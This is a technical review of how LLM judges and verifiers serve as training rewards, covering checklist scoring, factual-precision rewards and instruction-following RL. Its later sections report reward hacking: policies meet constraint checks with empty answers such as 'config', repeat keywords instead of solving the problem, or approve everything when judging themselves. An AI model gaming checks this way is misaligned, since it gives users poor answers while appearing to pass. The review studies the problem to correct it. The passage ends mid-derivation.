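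Averaging the answers reduces the effect of a judging mistake, because one wrong answer among n changes the score by only 1/n. But a real violation also changes it by only 1/n, as with RewardAgent's average. *Soft-SVeRL* reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, approves 87.3% of the requirements a response meets and rejects 71.7% of those it breaks. At those rates, if one response meets every requirement and another breaks exactly one, the average ranks the pair correctly about 80% of the time with one requirement, 70% with five and 65% with ten, assuming errors are independent and ties count as half. Accuracy falls because both responses meet all the added requirements, so judging them adds only noise.

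That calculation fits Wen and colleagues' finding that judges rank responses less accurately as the number of constraints grows. Averaging helps more when responses differ on many items, as an excellent answer and a careless one usually do.

In practice, a judge's errors are seldom independent. If each of K judgements has variance v, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean is:

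v × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

With ρ = 0, the variance falls to v/K. With ρ = 0.3, it never falls below 30% of v, however many judgements the system averages. A judge that misclassifies an unusual bullet-point format will probably make the same mistake each time. The mistake does little harm to a ranking if it affects both responses equally, but it can reverse the order if only one of them uses that format.

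### When partial credit misleads

*Soft-SVeRL* compares two training rewards. One is a single verdict on the whole response, and the other is the average of K verdicts on checklist items. Unlike IF-RewardBench, it uses a separate call for each item. In its analysis, the ideal reward is 1 if the response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The mean squared error measures how far each reward differs from this ideal, and includes both random noise and systematic bias.

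Let p be the chance that the verifier approves a correct response and q the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. For single items, the matching rates are p′ and q′. If m is the share of requirements that an incorrect response meets, the errors are:

| Response | One verdict | Average over K items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − p | (1 − p′)² + p′(1 − p′)/K |
| Incorrect | 1 − q | (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)m)² + at most 1/(4K) |

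The last column assumes independent errors. A longer checklist reduces the terms divided by K but leaves the squared terms unchanged. These are the measured rates, in per cent:

| Verifier | p | q | p′ | q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7 | 66.2 | 87.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 71.2 |

Splitting the judgement into a checklist makes the smaller verifier's reward much more accurate for correct responses but less accurate for near misses. When a task has five requirements, using a checklist instead of a single verdict reduces the error for a correct response from 0.52 to 0.04. For a response that breaks one requirement, the error rises from 0.34 to about 0.60, because the response still earns credit for the other four.

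*Soft-SVeRL* reports that its test for acceptable bias holds for 81.5% of sampled responses. Given the rates above, the test can hold only for responses that meet all of their requirements or almost none. The remaining 18.5% must be partly correct responses, which are common when requests have several constraints.

The analysis may overstate the harm to training. The training used GRPO, which compares responses to the same request, so a near miss with a reward of 0.76 does little damage if correct responses score 0.87.

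The low values of p also call for caution, because *Soft-SVeRL* takes its labels from rule-based checks, which ignore content. One example prompt asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the rules, but a judge of the whole response may reject it on the grounds that both are political fiction. The rejection then counts as an error, even though the user did specify the genre.

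### Training with one verdict or many

The training results confirm that splitting matters most with a weaker verifier. These are the IFEval scores of Command R7B after training, in per cent. It started at 73.9, and training with the exact rules took it to 88.9:

| Verifier | One verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 | 85.0 |

With the smaller verifier, one verdict produced two-thirds of the total improvement, and the checklist added the remaining 3.4 points, or about 18 of IFEval's 541 prompts. With the larger verifier, one verdict beat the checklist by about three prompts. The larger verifier with one verdict also beat the smaller one with a checklist, the same pattern as with GLM-4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash.

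The checklist still had an advantage in mathematics. With the larger verifier, the policy scored 90.2% on MATH500 after checklist training and 88.0% after training with a single verdict. The researchers suggest that partial credit gives more informative feedback.

The quality of the checklist mattered too. In shorter runs, the researchers varied who wrote it:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
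|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints from the dataset | 85.9 | 86.6 |

With the smaller verifier, DeepSeek-R1's checklists produced a policy 7.3 points better than Command R7B's own checklists did. Some of the apparent gain from splitting therefore comes from using a stronger model to write the checklists. But a good checklist could not make up for a poor verifier. When the untrained Command R7B judged DeepSeek-R1's items, the policy ended at 73.8%, no better than it started.

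The policy did even worse when it kept judging itself as it trained. Its IFEval score fell to 55.1% because it learned to approve almost everything. Labelled examples, repeated verdicts and a penalty for approving failed responses prevented this, but the best score was only 77.0%.

### Checklists that miss the difference

A checklist written from the request alone can direct a judge's attention to the wrong things. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested several judges on RewardBench 2 with and without such checklists. These are best-of-4 accuracies in per cent:

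| Judge | Checklist written by | Constraints | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No checklist | 30.0 | 52.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 34.7 | 45.3 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | No checklist | 46.7 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Itself | 46.7 | 52.8 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No checklist | 45.0 | 69.1 | 68.0 |
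| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Itself | 56.7 | 65.0 | 60.9 |

Checklists raised accuracy on constraints for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, but lowered accuracy on facts and safety. There are only 60 constraint items, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain amounts to seven items. The loss on facts was measured on 375 items and appears with every judge in the table.

Yue and colleagues sampled 200 failed judgements by Qwen3-8B, using its own checklists, from each part of the benchmark and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify the failures. The largest category was missing criteria, at 34.2%, followed by criteria that were misaligned or too rigid, at 24.1%. Both were especially common in factuality, safety and relevance to the question.

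The penicillin checklist described earlier is missing a criterion in this way, since it gives Response A credit for a false year. Rigid criteria cause the opposite problem. If the checklist required the hospital's name, it would penalise a correct answer for omitting a detail the user never asked for.

In mathematics and constraints, many failures occurred because the judge answered a checklist item incorrectly, even though the item specified the right check.

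*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve evaluation. Items with a negative effect often overlapped with ones people had written, so human editing may not remove every bad item.

Yue and colleagues instead propose guiding the judge with one set of instructions for a whole type of task. A language model writes several versions from 100 labelled examples, and the system keeps the version that works best on them. The instructions can describe how to compare responses and what to prioritise. They raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 76.1% on constraints and 84.4% on factuality, well above its results with checklists. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test items, so the instructions may partly reflect how that benchmark's wrong answers were made. They also helped less on a test that mixed several subjects,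 where Qwen3-8B did not improve.

### Reasoning, votes and finer scores

Longer reasoning can replace a checklist in some cases. In the RewardBench 2 results above, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's constraint accuracy by 16.7 points, more than either checklist did, and adding a checklist to the reasoning gave no further gain. This may be because a judge that reasons already lists the requirements itself.

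On IF-RewardBench, however, the two worked together. Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off, and separately had each judge vote several times:

| Judge and method | Overall | By constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 without reasoning | 0.253 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6 with reasoning | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| GLM-4.6 with reasoning, seven votes | 0.304 | 0.484 |
| Qwen-3-32B without reasoning | 0.106 | 0.253 |
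| Qwen-3-32B with reasoning | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-3-32B with reasoning, seven votes | 0.163 | 0.298 |

Without reasoning, the checklist helped GLM-4.6 very little, perhaps because the judge has to settle about five questions in one pass. Qwen-3-32B gained about as much from the checklist with or without reasoning. Seven votes without a checklist helped both judges less than a checklist with a single vote, and nine votes were no better than seven. Voting can cancel random errors, but it can't help if the judge keeps overlooking the same constraint. Even with a checklist and seven votes, GLM-4.6 still did worse than Gemini-3-Flash with neither.

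Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, compared splitting with repetition and finer scores on a different kind of task. Their judge reads two attempts by an AI agent at a command-line task and rates each from 1 to 20. The system doesn't simply take the most likely rating. It multiplies each possible rating by the probability the model gives it and adds up the results, so a model that puts 60% on 14 and 40% on 15 gives a score of 14.4. It then averages over K repetitions and C criteria:

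score = (1 / CK) × Σ over criteria and repetitions of Σ (probability of rating × rating)

The finer score avoids ties. In one example, a judge with a five-point scale tied two attempts in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct one in the other 12. With the 20-point average, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities contained useful information that rounding had removed.

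With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, pairwise accuracy on the Terminal-Bench V2 tasks changed as follows:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Finest rating scale instead of the coarsest | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repetitions instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Splitting the judgement helped by two to three points, about as much as repeating it. Some of that gain may come from averaging three ratings instead of using one, which would reduce noise even if all three used the same criterion.

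A stronger model's reasoning helped more than any of these changes. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 analyse both attempts, then passed its analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With a single evaluation, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.7% for Gemini alone. GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings were right 74.9% of the time, but they tied on 10.9% of pairs, and every tie counted as an error. Breaking those ties at random would have raised GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4% without Gemini.

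## Can verifiers catch factual errors well enough to serve as a reward?

Factual verifiers are accurate enough to train a policy to make fewer false claims. In two experiments described below, training on a verifier's judgements cut the share of wrong or unsupported claims in long answers by 23 and 24 percentage points. However, rewarding accuracy alone also teaches a policy to say less or stray from the question, so researchers add other terms to the reward or limit how far the policy can change. Language models measured nearly all of these gains, so it's uncertain how much of the improvement people would see.

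### Checking a response claim by claim

The usual method has four steps. A language model splits the response into short claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. A search finds evidence for each claim. A language model then reads the evidence and labels each claim supported or unsupported. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose a user asks how penicillin was discovered, and the response makes these ten claims:

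| Claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin | Supports it |
| He discovered it in 1928 | Supports it |
| He worked at St Mary's Hospital in London | Supports it |
| A mould had contaminated one of his dishes | Supports it |
| Bacteria near the mould had died | Supports it |
| The mould belonged to the genus *Penicillium* | Supports it |
| A team in Oxford developed penicillin into a medicine | Supports it |
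| Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945 | Supports it |
| The prize was for chemistry | Contradicts it (the prize was for medicine) |
| A window in Fleming's laboratory was open that night | Nothing either way |

The precision is 8/10, or 80%. The false claim about chemistry and the unverified claim about the window lower it equally.

FActScore introduced this approach in 2023 and checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) used web search instead. VeriScore (2024) also used web search but extracted only claims that evidence could confirm, which lets it cover a wider range of topics.

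These tools don't always agree with people, but people also make mistakes. SAFE's developers reported that its labels matched crowdworkers' on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76.

The time and money spent on checking matter more in training than in testing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite an estimate that it costs $4 to have a person check one long response. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response because it runs most of its steps in sequence. The team ran the steps in parallel, with language models on 32 H100 processors, and cut the average to under five seconds. Their training run needed about 16,000 checks, which would take 22 days in sequence at the original speed, or cost about $64,000 if people did them.

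### Why precision alone is a poor reward

The single sentence "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" has a precision of 100%, so it beats the ten-claim response. More generally, suppose a response has F supported claims out of T, and the policy could add another claim that has a probability p of being supported. The expected precision rises only if:

(F + p) / (T + 1) > F / T, which means p > F / T

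A policy with a precision of 80% therefore raises its reward only by adding claims that are more than 80% likely to pass. Its best strategy is to state only the claim most likely to pass. A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is 0/0, and the designers have to choose its reward.

A long answer can also earn a high score without being useful. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

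### Adding relevance and detail

The Meta team's reward has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero. It also lowers the scores of very short answers, since one supported claim by itself scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91. The second part increases with the number of supported claims. The third part, preference, is 1 if an LLM judge rates the response above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two parts, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

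The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 questions that call for factual answers. For 3,000 of them, the policy wrote ten responses with reasoning, and the team fine-tuned it on the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO. These are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's:

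| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

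Training on precision alone did not shorten these answers, perhaps because of the added 1, but GPT-4o judged them less favorably. Adding the detail term lowered its judgments further, because the policy added true general statements that had little to do with the question. The preference term solved most of the problem. The team trained its main model with a detail weight of zero, so that model's results come from precision and preference alone.

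The team also tried DPO, with pairs chosen for their difference in precision. The resulting policy's precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Reinforcement learning on precision alone gave a win rate of 43.5%, so the preference term seems to account for about 11 points of the 17-point gap in win rate between DPO and the main model.

For the final tests, the team used the original VeriScore, which relies on different language models from the training version, so a good score is less likely to mean that the policy merely learned one model's quirks. This doesn't protect against weaknesses that both versions share, such as trusting an inaccurate web page. No people checked the answers.

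Reasoning models are especially prone to factual errors. On the same benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 has a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not use long reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 test items that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. They argue that a reward based only on the final answer does not discourage such steps.

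Li and Ng's method scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. It adds the average to the reward for a correct final answer. It also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences, so if a response does better than the others but contains a false sentence, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest more likely. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better results in mathematics, but the method needs evidence for each training question.

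### One verdict on the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). The ten-claim response gets 0 because a document contradicts its claim about the prize for chemistry. Without that claim it would get 1, since no document contradicts the claim about the open window.

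Ignoring claims without evidence matters when a response loses the whole reward for one failed claim. Suppose searches find no support for 5% of true claims. If missing support counted as an error, an accurate response with 20 claims would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Documents should contradict true claims much less often. If they contradicted 0.5% of them, the same response would pass 90% of the time. But an invented detail passes if no document mentions the subject.

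The training requests came from WildChat, and GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each request, the team searched Google in advance using the answer stored in the dataset and saved up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole response in one step. This was two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

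These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 87.2 |
| LLM judge's overall rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 82.2 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 88.7 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 85.2 |

The LLM judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

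Binary RAR and VeriScore produced similar accuracy on long answers, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The paper does not mention a preference term in its VeriScore reward. In the Meta experiments, leaving out that term also lowered the win rate, so the full Meta reward might have avoided much of that drop. The team stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so those benchmarks helped determine which model they reported.

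Training with binary RAR mostly removed wrong claims from the policy's biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know". The published percentages imply these results for PopQA, the set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test:

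| Test | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The policy gave up a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

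Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so the policy never gets a higher reward by risking an answer. It keeps answering mainly because it is penalised for drifting from the starting model. In one experiment, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers when this penalty was set to 0.001. A penalty of 0.003 prevented this.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, uses a reward that encourages a policy to attempt an answer. A short answer gets 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is wrong, so a guess has a higher expected reward than a refusal whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. That threshold would be more appropriate for a quiz than for questions about medicine doses, where a wrong answer can do harm.

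Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried giving partial credit. When the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy added true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly.

### Rewarding the information a question calls for

A third design specifies what a useful answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, have GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist of information for every question. A third model merges the two lists and divides the points into required and optional ones. The coverage score is:

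coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), if any required point is missing

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), if none is missing

For penicillin, the required points might be the discoverer, the year, the place and what Fleming saw, and the optional points might be the Oxford team and the Nobel Prize. An answer with three of the four required points scores 0.6. An answer with all four and one optional point scores 0.9.

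The full reward is:

reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

Grounding is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if any sentence lacks it. The support must come from the supplied document or, if there is none, from the verifier's general knowledge. The team trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B on 4,000 requests, half of them with documents. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

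| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but the answers left out more of what the question called for. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the team added a fixed penalty for answers too short to check. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the same weakness in checklist rewards and proposes adding a precision score, the share of the response's content that is both necessary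 and correct.

The share of fully grounded answers makes longer answers look worse, because each extra sentence is another chance to fail. If sentences failed independently at the same rate, the table would imply that about 91% of the original model's factual sentences had support, rising to 93% after training on grounding alone and 95% after training on grounding, coverage and preference. This estimate is rough because the averages combine four tests of very different difficulty, but it suggests that the combined reward didn't make answers longer by sacrificing accuracy.

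One of those tests also distorts the coverage figures. On biographies written from memory, the original model covered about 39% of the points, and every trained version covered about 4%. On the other three tests, average coverage was 48% for the original model, 43% with grounding alone, 55% with detail and preference, and 65% with the checklist. The published average therefore understates how much the detail term helped, although the checklist still did better.

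The rewards rank the possible penicillin answers differently. This table leaves out the preference term, which adds at most 0.1 to the second and fourth rewards:

| Answer | Precision | F / (T + 1) | Binary RAR | Grounding and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only the eight supported claims | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Only the discoverer's name | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
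| "I don't know" | Undefined | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Only F / (T + 1) scores the ten-claim answer above the one-sentence answer. The checklist doesn't prevent short answers by itself, because a single unsupported sentence lowers the score by more than full coverage can raise it. The separate penalty for very short answers is therefore important.

### Verifying an answer without seeing it

An LLM judge that reads a fluent answer may accept its claims because they sound right. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to try to prevent this. The Solver answers a question from supplied documents. The Proposer turns that answer into short questions, each paired with the Solver's answer to it. The Checker sees the questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answers.

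If the documents date Fleming's discovery of penicillin to 1928 and the Solver wrote 1938, the Proposer might generate the question "In what year did Fleming discover penicillin?" The Checker would answer 1928, and the mismatch would reveal the error. MARCH gives a reward of 0 if every answer matches and −1 if any differs. The same language model plays all three roles, and training updates it on both the Solver's answers and the Checker's.

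MARCH tests faithfulness to documents rather than truth, and its prompts cover only numbers. If the documents gave 1938, the Checker would approve that date. If the Solver credited the discovery to Florey, the Proposer would have no number to ask about.

MARCH raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on two sets of faithfulness tests, RAGTruth and FaithBench, from 55% to 75%. Its score on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay within a supplied document, rose from 57% to 85% after training on biomedical questions and to 80% after training on general ones. The team chose which version of the model to report based on its average score on the test benchmarks, so these results are probably somewhat too high.

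The strict reward worked better than one that subtracted the share of wrong claims, averaging 59.0% against 51.9% over seven tests when the team trained only the Solver. This agrees with the binary RAR results, but Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a strict grounding reward made answers less complete. Much of the difference between these findings comes from the tests. Most of MARCH's tests measure faithfulness or short factual answers, so a policy loses little by leaving out details.

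Training the Checker as well raised the average to 61.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from questions that require combining several documents, while the FACTS Grounding score fell from 80.1% to 76.6%. The main experiments all kept the Checker blind, so they don't show how much the blinding contributed.

The Proposer also asked fewer questions as training went on, because each question is a chance for a mismatch. Telling it to ask at least three largely stopped the decline, but three questions still leave most of a long answer unchecked.

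### Reward models that search before judging

A search-using reward model can compare two responses without checking every claim. OPENREWARD, the judge built by Hu and colleagues, can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers and the medical database PubMed. Its training reward is:

reward = verdict + 0.5 × tool choice, if the verdict is correct

reward = 0, if the verdict is wrong

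"Verdict" is 1 if the judge chose correctly between the responses, and "tool choice" is 1 if it used a suitable search tool. Without the "tool choice" term, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When the team rewarded suitable searches even after a wrong verdict, the judge searched too much.

On test pairs made like its training data, OPENREWARD scored 91.3%, while RM-R1, which had the same training data but no tools, scored 68.0%. This test suits search unusually well because a search could find the document each correct response was based on, or a similar document. OPENREWARD's advantage almost disappeared on benchmarks from other sources.

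The effect on a trained policy was also small. Hu and colleagues used each judge to label UltraFeedback pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO. The policy's average on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0% with OPENREWARD and to 47.1% with RM-R1. With OPENREWARD, most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the TriviaQA score didn't improve.

### Several pages with one origin

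Several pages that support a claim aren't always better evidence than one. If three websites copied the false date 1938 from the same school handout, a verifier that counted pages would treat them as three separate sources.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), Zhao, Hao and colleagues looked for this problem in 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a correctness check. In 33% of the answers, the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict between the retrieved pages.

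Their reward model asks up to six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer describe the agreement accurately, or say which sources disagree?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer give more weight to authoritative and recent sources?

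The label is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

Real answers seldom reached the last questions, so the team created training examples by rewriting answers and, where necessary, adding pages to the search results. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters gave exactly the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3%. The best general model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% but wrote about six times as much text per case.

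The team used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed search results. After training, the average label given by a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.8 to 4.2. Much of the improvement came simply from citing relevant pages. The share of answers that failed the first question fell from 36% to 4%, while the share that passed every question rose only from 5% to 10%.

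This reward measures how an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether the answer is true. An answer can pass all six questions if two independent pages contain the same error. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining the reward with a correctness check.

### When search helps and which errors remain

Search helps most when a judge lacks the necessary knowledge and can use what it finds. In tests by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained only one or two points per subject from tools that helped GPT-4o much more. Search can also distract a judge that already knows enough, which may be why RewardAgent did slightly worse when it searched Google than when it relied on its language model's memory.

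Old or unreliable pages can make a verifier reject a true claim. For example, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia will contradict a correct answer about who holds an office today. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to give the outdated name.

When a search finds nothing about a claim, no labelling rule is right every time. A verifier that requires support will reject the claim about the open window even if it is true, which discourages obscure facts. One that looks only for contradictions will accept the claim even if the policy invented it, so invented details go unpunished where documents are scarce. The saved pages used for binary RAR may add to this problem, because the team found them by searching for a different answer to the same request.

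Splitting a response into claims can also remove the context that makes a claim true. The instructions for MARCH's Proposer give the example "In 2025, 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing". If the question becomes "How many people will take the bar exam in 2025?", the Checker may find a national figure and report a mismatch, even though the original sentence was correct. Comparing the whole response with the documents preserves the context, but the verifier then has to detect a single wrong number among many correct ones.

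## What goes wrong when a model is trained against verifiers?

A verifier that is accurate on a fixed set of responses can become less accurate during training, because training changes the responses. Responses that earn a high reward become more common, including those the verifier accepts by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. One verifier in the review rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. That test involved no training, but a policy also gets stronger as it trains.

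Even a verifier that is always right can produce a worse policy, because training doesn't reward qualities the verifier doesn't check. This happened with factuality rewards that gave "I don't know" full marks, and it also happens with rewards for obeying constraints.

### Training on constraints that code can check

IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and many models do well on those but not on others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ai2's IFBench, which tests models on 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50%.

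The team also developed a training method, IF-RLVR. It adds constraints to ordinary requests, checks each one with a short program, and trains the policy with GRPO. The training constraints were the 25 from IFEval and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench (Ai2). These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had already had preference training, in per cent:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench (Ai2) | AlpacaEval |
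|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with a preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on one set of constraints therefore helped considerably with unfamiliar ones. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, where accuracy rose from 7% to 48%. Training prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than those with up to three, although no test prompt has more than three. The policy did worse on IFEval when the training and test constraints used separate ranges of numbers, for example when it trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test used limits of 1 to 20.

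The model's general answers got worse after training. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two. Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the rest of the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's responses lower than the original model's.

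In an extreme case, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The policy wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

To reduce this, the team added a generic reward model. For a prompt with one constraint, the combined reward is:

reward = 2, if the response passes the check and the reward model scores it above 7

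reward = 0.5, if it passes but scores 7 or less

reward = 0, if it fails the check

This makes good use of a generic reward model, since code checks the constraint and the reward model only has to judge the answer. RewardAgent adds scores that are on different scales. The threshold avoids this, but someone has to choose it, and the team set it near the reward model's average score.

The preference score prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench (Ai2) shrank from 19 points to about 4.5, which is 13 or 14 prompts. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt, so the preference score may not account for the whole difference.

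### Measuring the answer apart from the constraint

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* examines this loss of quality in more detail. It measures constraint satisfaction with the programs from IFBench (Ai2) and response quality with a language-model judge. The judge is given the request without its constraints and rates the response from 1 to 10.

The problem also affects leading models from 2026. Three judges in the study rated their responses, and the models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, averaged 9.33 for quality on one request without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but averaged 2.00.

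A comparison between different companies' models can't show that training caused the problem. Better evidence comes from the OLMo 3 family, for which Ai2 published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. That training included other tasks too, so the researchers also trained five models on constraints alone. These are the averages, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge:

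| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF, the study's correction | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since a constraint such as "never repeat a word" makes it hard to write a good recipe. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already passed the check. On those prompts, a better answer that met the constraint was possible, but the policy had stopped giving it.

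The losses were largest for constraints on individual words, where responses also became much shorter. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model's explanation met the constraint and was rated 7. After IF-RLVR, the model answered with the single word "config", which also met the constraint but was rated 1.

### A correction based on likelihood

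The study derives its correction from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then:

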